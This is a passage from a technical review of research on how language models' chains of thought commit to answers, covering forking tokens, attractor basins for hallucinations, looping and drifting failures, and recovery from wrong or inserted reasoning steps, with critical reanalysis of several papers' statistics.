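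The model-benchmark pairs with the highest accuracy had narrower support, fewer switches and earlier commitment than average. Instruction tuning moved models in the same direction, as did larger size, though less consistently. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the pairs with the shortest chains had broader support and later commitment, and suggest that this profile suits efficiency. But these chains averaged only 56 tokens and 18.6% accuracy, so many probably ended before solving the problem.

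### Forks

In the example, one step accounted for most of the movement. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this is common, and that replacing one likely token with another can change a chain's outcome. The paper calls such tokens forking tokens.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions per task. For each question, the model generated one reply by greedy decoding. At every position in that reply, the researchers took up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations after each. Sampling for one question used about a million tokens. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the answer distribution along the reply.

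One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the 34th token, when greedy decoding chose "Mia". The model then named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the distribution over answers became concentrated on her. If the token had been "Robin", most continuations would have ended with a different answer. In a GSM8K problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The right answer, 21, was also the most likely at the start but later disappeared from the distribution.

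In both cases, the most likely next tokens led away from the answer that was most likely at the start. This can happen because the averaging rule doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which follows a single path that can end in an answer few sampled chains would give.

How often the statistical model found at least one sudden change depended heavily on the task. It found one in 63% of replies on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43% on MMLU, in 27% on GSM8K and in none on a coin-flip puzzle. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely sampling would be to reach the end of the reply without once drawing a token that leads to a very different distribution. If $h(t)$ is the probability of drawing such a token at position $t$, this survival rate is

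$$S=\prod_t\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

(The paper gives the formula as $1-\prod_t h(t)$, which would be close to 1 whenever such tokens are rare. Its results are low, so they presumably come from the usual formula.) The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. As with switches of strategy, small risks at each token add up over a long reply.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that language models are often "just a single token away" from a very different answer. Their estimates may exaggerate this. They weight each of 30 sampled continuations by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample, so a few continuations can dominate the result.

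Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) later sampled far more densely in *Forking Fast*. They drew 200 continuations for each likely token on 100 MMLU questions, and 1,000 on two questions. They resampled Llama 3 8B at every token and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation of the same size at every sentence. With so many samples, most of the jitter disappeared. The answer distribution was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few forks. The error fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, as expected if the jitter comes from sampling rather than from the model being sensitive to every word.

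The present method uses this pattern to reduce the number of samples needed. An algorithm divides the chain at the sudden changes, or forks, then averages the answer counts of neighbouring positions within each stretch. With this smoothing, 30 continuations at every fourth token gave about the same accuracy as 99 without it. For jumps of 0.20 or more, where accuracy matters most, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw counts. That comparison covered 21 questions, so most of the 100 questions apparently had no fork of that size.

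The method needs testing on models of other sizes and with longer continuations, because both models had 8 billion parameters and continuations stopped at 400 tokens for one and 1,536 for the other. According to the paper, an autonomous AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

The third premise of the argument for confinement is that a chain seldom leaves a strategy once it has begun one. Forks make this premise more precise, because the chance of switching to another answer is concentrated in a few tokens. Before a fork, the prompt and the text so far have left the outcome open, so a wrong answer that follows doesn't prove that the prompt ruled out the right one. After the fork, the model may write hundreds of tokens without changing the answer distribution.

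Bachmann and colleagues found something similar in much longer chains. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per reply on AIME 2024, sampled 128 continuations at each of 20 points, and analysed the chains that ended correctly. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these chains contained a step that raised the potential by at least 40 percentage points. Some of these steps were recognisable insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical, and others were simple sums that the model tended to get wrong.

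The potential also fell by at least 30 points partway through 41% of the correct chains from Qwen3-0.6B and 18% of those from Qwen3-32B, so chains often recover from a large drop. Bachmann and colleagues associate such drops with reasoning models, but they also occurred in 40% of the correct chains from Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't a reasoning model.

The finding that half or more of the correct chains weren't monotonic is weaker evidence. A chain failed this test if its potential fell by more than 10 points in any step. With 128 continuations per point, noise alone would make a curve that is really flat at 50% fail about two times in three.

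### Early commitment

Bachmann and colleagues also measured what they call stability, the share of continuations that end in the same answer as the original chain, whether or not it is right:

$$\text{stability}_k = p_k(\text{the chain's own final answer})$$

The stability curves of right and wrong answers looked much alike, and the researchers conclude that models can commit to a wrong answer very early in their reasoning. They show these curves for only two AIME questions, one with Qwen2.5 1.5B and one with Qwen2.5 7B, so the evidence establishes that early commitment happens but not how often. Both models are small, and neither was trained for long reasoning.

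The value at position 0 matters most for confinement. If a wrong answer has a stability of 0.9 before the first token, the prompt has nearly determined it. If stability starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.9 after fifty tokens, the answer was mostly determined by the chain's opening, and a fresh attempt would probably reach a different one. On a curve with few points, both cases would look like early commitment.

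The turning point came later in similar measurements on AI agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* sampled continuations from points in 47 failed runs of agents trying to fix software.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) identifies the decisive step in a run by the largest drop in the chance of success. This step came at a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. Only four runs lost the task within the first five steps, so the initial instructions alone seldom made failure inevitable.

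Early commitment is not a fault in itself. On the pens question, a good model gives 29 in every continuation from the first cut onwards, so its commitment time is zero. Models tend to commit early on easy questions like this one and to answer them correctly, which explains at least part of the link between early commitment and accuracy. Late commitment is not a sign of careful reasoning. In 20% of the correct AIME chains from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point. Bachmann and colleagues attribute such late rises almost entirely to lucky guesses.

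Early commitment is a problem when the answer is wrong and the model could have found the right one. Resampling one chain can show that the answer is wrong, but showing that the model could have found the right one requires other starting points, such as a different first token. Even when both are true, the commitment may not be final. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models escaped early wrong commitments in 16–20% of cases and late ones in 10–11%.

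*PRISM* (2026) distinguishes premature commitment from overthinking by what a model does after it finds a candidate answer, and reports that failed chains are more likely to get stuck in unproductive rounds of checking. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) separates early instability, which a model can often correct, from late instability, which is harder to recover from. A change of answer early in a chain may therefore be a good sign.

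### Settled answers and changing states

A model's internal states keep changing after its answer distribution settles. The full state changes with every token the model writes, and the residual stream at the newest position keeps changing too. After reaching 29, a model might add the 7 pens back to check the result, then write a sentence about Ana. Its states during these two steps are quite different, though the probability of 29 stays near 1.

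The distances Sun and colleagues measured suggest that this movement can be large. In correct solutions, the instruction-trained Llama's state moved further between the last step and the answer marker than between the last two steps. By then the model had usually written out the calculation, so the answer was presumably settled, though nobody resampled those chains to check. Sun and colleagues also found that training for reasoning mainly makes states converge faster on regions associated with ending the reply. A model can approach such a region because it is about to finish, whatever its answer.

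A small change in the text can produce a large change in the outcome. "Mia" and "Robin" each add one token to the same prefix, but the answer distributions after them are completely different. The answer distribution leaves out nearly everything about the model's internal state, so how far the state moves doesn't reliably predict how much the distribution changes.

Commitment also describes only what happens when the model continues undisturbed. Two chains may commit to the same wrong answer at the same point and both give it a probability of 0.95. A single sentence pointing out the error might change the answer in one chain, while in the other the model might explain the sentence away and return to its answer.

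## Wrong answers that are stable and wrong answers that are not

Several researchers use the terms attractor and basin, which come from the study of physical systems, to describe how hard it is to change an answer once a chain of thought has settled on it. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push. The bottom is an attractor, and its basin is the set of places from which the marble rolls back to it. For a language model, a basin is a set of states from which the model returns to the same outcome after a small disturbance. If wrong answers had deep basins, longer reasoning would seldom correct them.

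### What a test for a basin needs

To test stability, researchers have to specify what to disturb, by how much, and what counts as a return. Suppose a chain contains "12 + 3 = 15" for the pens question and is on course to answer 8. Researchers could add noise to the activations in one layer, replace one token, or insert a sentence that casts doubt on the addition. The chain might still end in 8 after the noise but not after the inserted sentence. The size of the disturbance matters because a large enough one, such as pasting in a full correct solution, would presumably change almost any answer.

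After its text is changed, a model can't return to exactly the same state, because the altered text stays in its context and different texts almost surely produce different states. A return therefore has to mean reaching the same final answer, or at least a nearby state. It could happen in either of two processes, since the state changes from layer to layer while the model handles one token, and from token to token as the text grows. Trapping in the first process doesn't imply trapping in the second.

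Because the model samples its tokens, it returns only with some probability. For an answer $a$ and a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$, the two quantities to compare are

$$R(\varepsilon)=P(a\mid\text{chain disturbed by }\varepsilon),\qquad b=P(a\mid\text{fresh attempt at the prompt})$$

Suppose 80% of fresh attempts at a question end in the same wrong answer. If a disturbance erased all of a chain's progress, the model would in effect start again, and 80% of the disturbed chains would still end in that answer. A return rate of 80% would then show only that the prompt makes that answer likely. To show that the chain itself is stuck, $R$ has to be clearly higher than $b$.

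### True and false completions of the same prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tested for basins by moving activations between runs that ended differently. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, and 61 short prompts. Fourteen prompts asked for facts ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"), 14 contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), and 22 concerned invented things such as the "Krasnov Effect". The other 11 covered arithmetic, common misconceptions and questions that need two steps. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each prompt at temperature 0.7. A program searched each completion for listed words and classed it as correct, a hallucination (a fluent but false statement), or neither.

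Twenty-seven prompts produced at least two correct completions and at least two hallucinations. They include 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise. (Akarlar's summary table lists 13, but that would make the total 28.) On the Myanmar prompt, 3 completions correctly named Naypyidaw, and 17 were hallucinations that named Yangon, the former capital.

Akarlar stored the activations of correct and hallucinated runs for eight of the mixed prompts, then used them for activation patching at the first generated token. Akarlar copied the residual stream in one layer from a correct run into a hallucinated one to attempt a correction, or in the other direction to attempt a corruption, and let the model continue. Akarlar ran three trials per prompt, or 24 for each layer and direction.

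Corruption succeeded in 87.5% of trials at its best layer, while correction succeeded in only 33.3% at its best layer. Patching layer 20 at four successive tokens instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations occupy a stable basin, which a run enters easily and leaves only under sustained intervention.

### A return to the usual answer

A simpler explanation is that patching disrupts the run, and the model then gives whatever answer the prompt usually produces. Without patching, fresh attempts at these prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time, so up to 89.6% could have been hallucinations. That upper limit is higher than the 87.5% hallucination rate after patching.

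The two explanations predict different things. If hallucinations had a deep basin, a run that started as a hallucination should end as one more often than a run that started correctly. If patching just restarts the run, its starting point shouldn't matter. Akarlar's appendix lists the results for every layer, and pooling all 28 gives 672 trials in each direction:

| Patched run | Ended correct | Ended as hallucination | Neither |
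|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated run with activations from a correct run | 15.9% | 67.3% | 16.8% |
| Correct run with activations from a hallucinated run | 15.5% | 68.0% | 16.5% |

The rows are almost identical, so the outcome depended neither on how the run started nor on which activations it received. In the terms above, $R$ is about equal to $b$. This would happen if, for example, the patched runs sampled their first token again. The asymmetry between corruption and correction then exists only because these prompts usually lead to hallucinations.

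The high figures for the best layers look like chance. With 24 trials and a true rate of 68%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points between layers, close to the 9.1 Akarlar reports. The highest of 28 equally effective layers would typically be two standard deviations above the average, or about 87%. The same calculation gives about 31% for correction. Results also varied when the same edit at layer 20 was repeated. The corruption rate was 87.5% in one series of trials and 58.3% in another, and the correction rate ranged from 12.5% to 33.3%. The correction rate rose over exactly the same range as Akarlar patched more tokens, so the evidence that correction needs sustained intervention is also weak.

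Akarlar ran controls only for correction. Copying in activations from a correct run on a different prompt gave 12.5% correct answers, and so did copying them from another hallucinated run on the same prompt. Akarlar describes corruption as exceeding the 10.4% baseline, but that baseline is the rate of correct answers, so the comparison is wrong. The matching control would copy activations from one correct run into another correct run on the same prompt. If many of those runs also became hallucinations, the disturbance from copying would be the cause. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per layer.

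Even a clean result would be weak evidence about long reasoning. On the Myanmar prompt, the model's first token already begins the name of a city, so there is no reasoning for a basin to stabilize.

### What the prompt contributes

The 27 mixed prompts are evidence that a prompt often doesn't determine the outcome. Nine other prompts produced a hallucination all 20 times, and eight of those were about invented things. Each of these nine could still produce other outcomes, with a combined probability of up to about 14%.

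Akarlar also trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. At layer 15, their predictions correlated at 0.776 with each prompt's hallucination rate, but the probes mostly recognised the type of question. The correlation was −0.05 within the prompts about invented things and −0.20 within those with a false premise. It was positive only within the factual prompts, at 0.45, and with 14 prompts that could be chance. Akarlar interprets this to mean that the prompt determines which of a few regimes the model enters, and the outcome within that regime depends on chance.

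A low hallucination rate doesn't mean the model knew the answer. When Akarlar grouped the states into five clusters, the one with the lowest hallucination rate (7%) contained six factual prompts. These appear to be the six about numbered US presidents, on which 2 of 120 completions were correct. The program classified nearly all of the other 118 completions as neither correct nor hallucinated.

### Rival pictures of the basins

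*Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (Awadhiya, ICLR 2026 workshop) proposes the reverse, that correct chains occupy deep, wide basins and hallucinations sit in sharp, unstable minima. The evidence is that the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K rose from 84.7% to 90.1% with a method that samples several chains and gives more weight to those with low "energy", a score based on their entropy. But a plain majority vote over several chains also tends to raise accuracy when a model is usually right, so this gain doesn't measure how wide any basin is.

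The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Phi-3.5 usually gets GSM8K questions right, and Qwen2.5-1.5B usually got Akarlar's eight prompts wrong. In both cases, the answer with the supposedly wide basin is the one the model gives most often.

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) define a basin more formally, as a ball of radius $r$ around a model's average state over 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as "The" or "Hello". A state that enters the ball should stay inside through the later layers, and all states inside should produce the same output whatever the input was. They prove that if every layer multiplies the distance to the centre by at most $\alpha<1$, a state that starts in the basin is at most $\alpha^n r$ from the centre after $n$ layers. With $\alpha=0.9$ and 20 layers, that is 12% of the radius.

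The proof assumes that the shrinking occurs, and it applies to layers rather than tokens. Processing starts again at the first layer for each new token, so a model could enter such a basin at one token and leave it at the next.

Their main experiment measures how well the distance to each group's average state separates true answers from hallucinations. These are some of the resulting AUCs:

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
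|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Questions needing several facts (MuSiQue) | 1.00 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.68 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that basins depend on the task because tasks differ in how many valid answers they have. They argue that a factual question has only one, so hallucinations collapse to a point, whereas a summary has many valid versions. The results for the two smaller models fit this explanation, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama separated misconceptions well and short factual questions badly. The separation therefore also depends on the model.

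Two groups of states can also lie far apart without pulling anything back, so separation alone does not show that there is a basin. The perfect score on MuSiQue appeared in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, before the model had computed much, so it more likely reflects some surface difference between the true and false texts. Cherukuri and Varshney report that pushing states of true answers towards the centre of the hallucinations raised the probability of hallucination. But as they describe the method, they measured that probability with a classifier trained on the same two groups, which would give a higher score to almost any state moved in that direction.

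On a third view, some wrong answers have no basin. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities. They argue that each memorised code has a basin and that a question about an unknown entity has none, so the state drifts and the model makes up a code. Of 60 questions about unknown entities, the state drifted in 29 and moved into the basin of a memorised code in the other 31.

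### Failures that settle

Longer reasoning shows the same variety, and we can sort failed chains by what happens to the answer. In a settled failure, one wrong answer becomes the leading candidate and remains so. In a looping failure, the chain keeps returning to the same checks or candidate answers without making progress. In a drifting failure, the chain reaches the right answer and then loses it. These groups overlap, since a chain can lose the right answer and then settle on a wrong one. Only a settled failure can be a stable wrong path, and it must also survive resampling and small disturbances.

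About half of the failed chains in *PRISM* appear to have settled on a wrong answer. *PRISM* tested four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general questions, and used another language model to label each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer. Of the failed chains, 49.3% had fewer than 100 steps. Half of these shorter chains first stated an answer at least 58% of the way through, and the typical one stated an answer in three separate passages. *PRISM* interprets this as premature commitment, but nobody disturbed these chains to test whether their answers would change.

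For short answers, *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, by Hu, Luo and colleagues, tests stability under a growing disturbance. They asked six models a question and repeated one sentence asserting some answer up to 1,000 times. They prove that, with more repetitions, the model's internal state at the point where it answers approaches a fixed limit that depends on the question, so even endless repetition may not make the model give the asserted answer. Intuitively, attention takes a weighted average, so once the copies of the sentence have almost all the weight, further copies hardly change the result.

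The limit determines which answer wins. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output vectors of the asserted answer and its rival, and $x_N$ is the final state after $N$ repetitions, the model prefers the asserted answer when

$$g_N=(u_a-u_b)\cdot x_N>0$$

If $g_N$ approaches a negative limit, the asserted answer loses however often the prompt repeats it. After 1,000 repetitions, most layers had stopped changing in nearly all combinations of model and dataset. So some answers withstand any number of repetitions of a competing answer. A different sentence, such as an argument for the asserted answer, could still change them. The result applies equally to right and wrong answers, and it comes from models that answered without reasoning.

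### Failures that loop

The other half of the failed chains in *PRISM*, 50.7%, had at least 100 steps. They typically stated a first answer 28% of the way through, and then had about eight separate passages that stated an answer. After the first of these passages, 90% of the steps did something other than state an answer. *PRISM* calls this overthinking. Its failed chains moved from computation to verification more often than its correct chains did (by 4.1 percentage points) and returned from verification to computation less often (by 5.9 points).

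The evidence from these loops is limited. A verification step was followed by another about 44% of the time overall, and this was 4.5 percentage points more likely in failed chains than in correct ones. That difference makes the average stretch of verification only about 0.14 steps longer in failed chains. The counts also don't distinguish a chain that alternates between several answers from one that states the same wrong answer eight times, which would be a stable failure with a lot of checking.

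In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for loops in the models' internal states. Across four models and six benchmarks, they compared how far the state had moved from its starting point in chains of different lengths. The distance grew roughly as the length to the power 0.82 in correct chains and to the power 0.53 in wrong ones, which is close to the 0.5 of a random walk. In a chain 16 times as long, the state would move about 9.7 times as far if the chain is correct and 4.3 times as far if it is wrong.

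Jiang and colleagues also sorted the stages of each chain into exploration, reflection and certainty. From exploration, wrong chains went back to reflection 37% of the time, compared with 25% for correct chains, and moved on to certainty less than 5% of the time, compared with 16%. When wrong chains reached certainty, they went straight back to reflection about half the time. The researchers call this pattern a hesitation loop.

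Jiang and colleagues measured the distances in eight directions. They used chains labelled right or wrong to pick directions along which correct chains vary more, so correct chains will tend to travel further in them whatever the reason for the errors. On the tasks they tested, the two measures of movement still predicted correctness almost as well without this selection, so it doesn't explain the whole difference. But that test doesn't cover the two growth rates.

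Even if the growth rates are accurate, they are evidence against a basin. A state held in a bounded region would stop moving away from its start, so the power would be close to zero. A random walk moves away slowly but without limit. Jiang and colleagues' result fits a random walk better than the confinement they describe in the wrong chains.

### Failures that drift

In a drifting failure, the model would have been right if it had stopped earlier. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each chain of thought after every line, added a sentence stating that the answer had suddenly become clear, and made the model answer. A chain counts as harmful overthinking if at least one of these early answers was right but the answer after the full chain was wrong.

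| Model and test | Final accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Right answer reached and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

In all four cases, at least half of the failed chains had produced the right answer at some point. This is evidence against the idea that a failed chain stays in a single wrong basin from start to finish. In one example from a test with images, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing.

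Some of these right answers must be guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so random guesses at ten different cuts would include the right one at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if guessing were the main cause, the effect should be larger on multiple-choice questions than on questions with free answers. In their tests with images, it was smaller, at 11% compared with 24%. This is evidence against that explanation, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes lucky guesses much rarer, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

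Caldarella and colleagues also followed chains after their first right answer. The probability that the answer was still right fell quickly and levelled off near 20% after about 100 further lines. The risk of continuing is probably lower than this curve suggests. The models in the image tests usually wrote far fewer than 100 lines, so the chains that lasted that long probably came from unusually hard questions.

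A forced answer can also stay the same for a while and then change. Stopping each chain once its answer had been unchanged for five lines lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two unchanged lines lowered it to 63.2%. Evidently, some chains would have corrected their answers if they had continued.

### Confidence on a wrong path

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, found that wrong reasoning chains often contain fewer uncertain steps than right ones, so uncertainty may be a poor sign that a chain is failing. They tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on science questions and programming tasks, and counted a step as uncertain when the most likely next token had a probability below some threshold. In most cases, uncertain steps made up a smaller share of the wrong chains, especially with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

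However, the models used Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted average of several likely tokens' vectors instead of the single sampled token used in an ordinary chain of thought. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging incompatible continuations adds noise, which builds up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported solution. They therefore switched to ordinary sampling whenever confidence was low. This beat Soft Thinking in nearly all tests, but switching at random also beat it in most cases, so part of the gain comes from sampling single tokens some of the time, regardless of confidence.

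That finding doesn't contradict the evidence for hesitation, because a model can be confident in the next token without being confident in its answer. A model that has already checked its work five times can predict the words of a sixth check very well, even if it would give a different answer after each check. A looping chain would therefore look confident because its text is repetitive. A chain that has settled on a wrong answer would also look confident, because there are few points left where its reasoning could go a different way.

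Liang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and uncertainty in their memory experiment. When the prompt gave one code for an entity and training had given another, the model produced the memorised first digit about 77% of the time. By the fifth digit, its accuracy on the memorised code was close to chance, but its uncertainty over the digits hadn't risen.

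## Whether a model recovers from a wrong beginning

A wrong beginning matters less if the model can still reach the right answer. The most direct test is to make the model continue from a wrong beginning, or prefix, such as "12 + 3 = 15" in the pens question, and measure the share of continuations that reach the right answer, called the recovery rate. Unlike activation patching, this test keeps the model in a state that text can produce.

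Experiments on whether a model recovers from a wrong beginning have produced nearly opposite results, largely because their setups differ. Some take the wrong text from the model's own failed runs, which contain the errors it makes in practice. Others insert text from elsewhere, which the model may recognise as wrong more easily but might never write itself. The wrong text can be one sentence or a complete solution. Recovery also depends on how many tokens remain, since a model that has used 7,000 of its 8,000 allowed tokens can fail simply for lack of room. A recovery rate means little without the model's normal accuracy on the same question, because 40% is poor if the model normally gets it right 90% of the time and excellent if it normally gets it right 5% of the time.

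### Tunnel vision

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. They sampled several solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, kept those with wrong answers, and cut them after 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens. The model then continued from these beginnings 16 times. Average accuracy fell as the wrong beginning got longer. Running out of tokens is unlikely to explain the drop, since 1,600 tokens is only 5% of the 32,000 that the same model could use per chain elsewhere in the paper.

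Wen and colleagues conclude that early tokens commit the model irreversibly to a line of thought, which they call tunnel vision. To avoid this, they propose sampling several chains in parallel. Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the evidence comes from failed runs, which aren't representative of all runs.

Hard questions produce more of the failed runs. Suppose a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its average accuracy is 50%. Nine out of ten failed runs will come from the hard question. If every failed run counts equally, accuracy after a harmless prefix would be 18%, and the drop from 50% could be mistaken for an effect of the prefix. Comparing against a prefix of length 0 avoids this error, provided that the average at each length covers the same runs.

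Failed runs also come disproportionately from bad openings, even among runs on the same question. Suppose 80% of runs on the pens question open by multiplying and then succeed 95% of the time, while 20% open by adding and succeed 20% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%. Four fifths of the failed runs opened by adding, so the average recovery rate from the failed runs' openings is only 35%.

The general rule follows from the averaging rule for answer probabilities. Let $p_0$ be the model's accuracy on a question and $p_k$ the probability of a right answer after the first $k$ tokens of a run. Over all runs, $p_k$ averages $p_0$. A run fails with probability $1-p_k$, so among failed runs the average is

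$$E[p_k\mid\text{run fails}]=\frac{E[p_k(1-p_k)]}{1-p_0}=p_0-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{1-p_0}$$

In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the average is $0.80-0.09/0.20=0.35$. The variance can't shrink as the text gets longer, so the average can't rise, and it reaches zero at the end of a failed run. Every such curve therefore starts at the model's normal accuracy and falls to zero, however good the model is at correcting itself. This assumes that continuations use the same sampling settings and total length limit as the original runs. Wen and colleagues were bound to find a decline unless the first 1,600 tokens had no bearing on the answer.

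The text still contributes to the decline, since a model that has written "12 + 3 = 15" is less likely to reach 29 than one that starts afresh. But only the speed of the decline is evidence about recovery, and even a fast decline doesn't identify the cause, because a failed run may differ from a successful one in method and style as well as errors. To isolate the effect of an error, researchers have to insert it into chains chosen without regard to how they ended, then compare the results with those from inserting a correct step of similar length and style into the same chains.

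### How fast accuracy falls

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and four versions of it with further training. They used the 131 MATH-500 questions that each of the five models answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once in 32 attempts. For each question and model, they took one wrong run and one right run, cut each at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each point.

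The right runs make the result much easier to interpret. Their average is $p_0+\operatorname{Var}(p_k)/p_0$, so the gap between the two curves on one question is

$$E[p_k\mid\text{succeeds}]-E[p_k\mid\text{fails}]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that the opening removes. It is 0 if the opening has no effect and 1 if it determines the outcome.

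| Further training | No prefix | After 30% of a wrong run | After 30% of a right run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 |
| Easy questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% | 29.6 |
| Questions of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 |
| Failed prefixes chosen for a success rate near 50% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 |
| Failed prefixes cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% | 15.6 |

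Without further training, the first 30% of a chain settled about 32% of the outcome. That is roughly what one would expect if the answer were settled at a steady pace from beginning to end. It's hard to square with the idea that the first few tokens usually lock the model in. After 30% of a wrong run, the model still had about three quarters of its normal chance of success. (The gap is only approximately the share settled, because right and wrong runs may differ in length, and 30% of each is then a different number of tokens.)

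The average may include some runs that have almost no chance of recovering. The escape rates in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* are much lower, but they are for chains that had already committed to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues' training data contain clearer evidence that a model's own text can hold it back. They selected 2,147 questions that the model answered correctly in 121 to 127 out of 128 attempts, and took one of the rare wrong runs on each. They cut these runs at different lengths, aiming for beginnings from which the model would succeed 50% of the time. Continuing from its own earlier text therefore made the model far less likely to answer questions it normally gets right. However, they deliberately chose rare beginnings, and about half of the continuations from them would still have recovered.

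### Running out of room

Jeon, Cho and colleagues report a sharper decline in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026). They took failed runs of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations per cut. In the runs they show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped steeply and stayed low. This fits the picture of forks and suggests that a failed run often has a usable beginning.

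The low rates at the late cuts are harder to interpret because the retained beginning and its continuation share one length limit, 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. Jeon and colleagues' timing test on AIME 2024 implies that Qwen3-4B wrote about 7,680 tokens per run on average, so most runs came close to that limit. Many of the failures were presumably unfinished rather than wrong. A continuation from 90% of the way through such a run has about 800 tokens left, so it could fail even if every earlier step was correct.

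### Errors inserted into sound reasoning

Models recovered far more often in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), where errors were inserted into chains that were going well. The researchers used mathematics, science and logic questions that all nine of their models had answered correctly. They cut each model's own correct chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, changed the last step, and sampled eight continuations. Some changes were hostile: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In one harmless version, another language model added a correct step.

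That harmless version nearly provides the comparison that failed runs can't, because the same outside model wrote both the correct steps and the wrong ones, so the correct steps were foreign to the chain too. Recovery was high in both cases. After one wrong step inserted 30% of the way through the logic chains, eight of the nine models still answered correctly between 94.2% and 99.8% of the time. The ninth, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues also used, did so 63.4% of the time. With five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the small model fell to 45.6%, while the best two stayed at 99.1%.

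The disturbance presumably caused only part of the 36.6-point gap between the small model's 63.4% and 100%. The model had answered each question correctly at least once, but it would probably fail some of them on a second attempt even without a disturbance.

These experiments also have a selection effect, but in the opposite direction. Chains that ended correctly are more likely to have had good openings, and the questions were within every model's ability. An error inserted halfway through a good solution leaves a correct first half in the text. The main measure is also lenient, because it counts a chain as recovered if at least five of its eight continuations are right. A model whose continuations are each 80% likely to be right would score 94%.

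The models often produced sentences expressing doubt right after the insertion, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step also made the rest of the reasoning 9% to 32% longer on average than in the original chain.

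Having another model paraphrase the whole chain up to the cut harmed accuracy more consistently than any of the errors did, although the paraphrase usually kept the meaning. The paraphrased text had about half the usual share of sentences expressing doubt, and the models continued in the same assertive style. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important means of recovery. That seems plausible, but the paraphrasing also changed many other things about the text.

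### Longer distractions

Recovery was worse when the inserted passage was long. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted a model's reasoning with a passage from its own reasoning about a different question. The passage was a fifth as long as the chain it came from, and they inserted it at the start of the interrupted chain or 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through. The average recovery rate was 74.9% on mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and 59.1% on programming questions.

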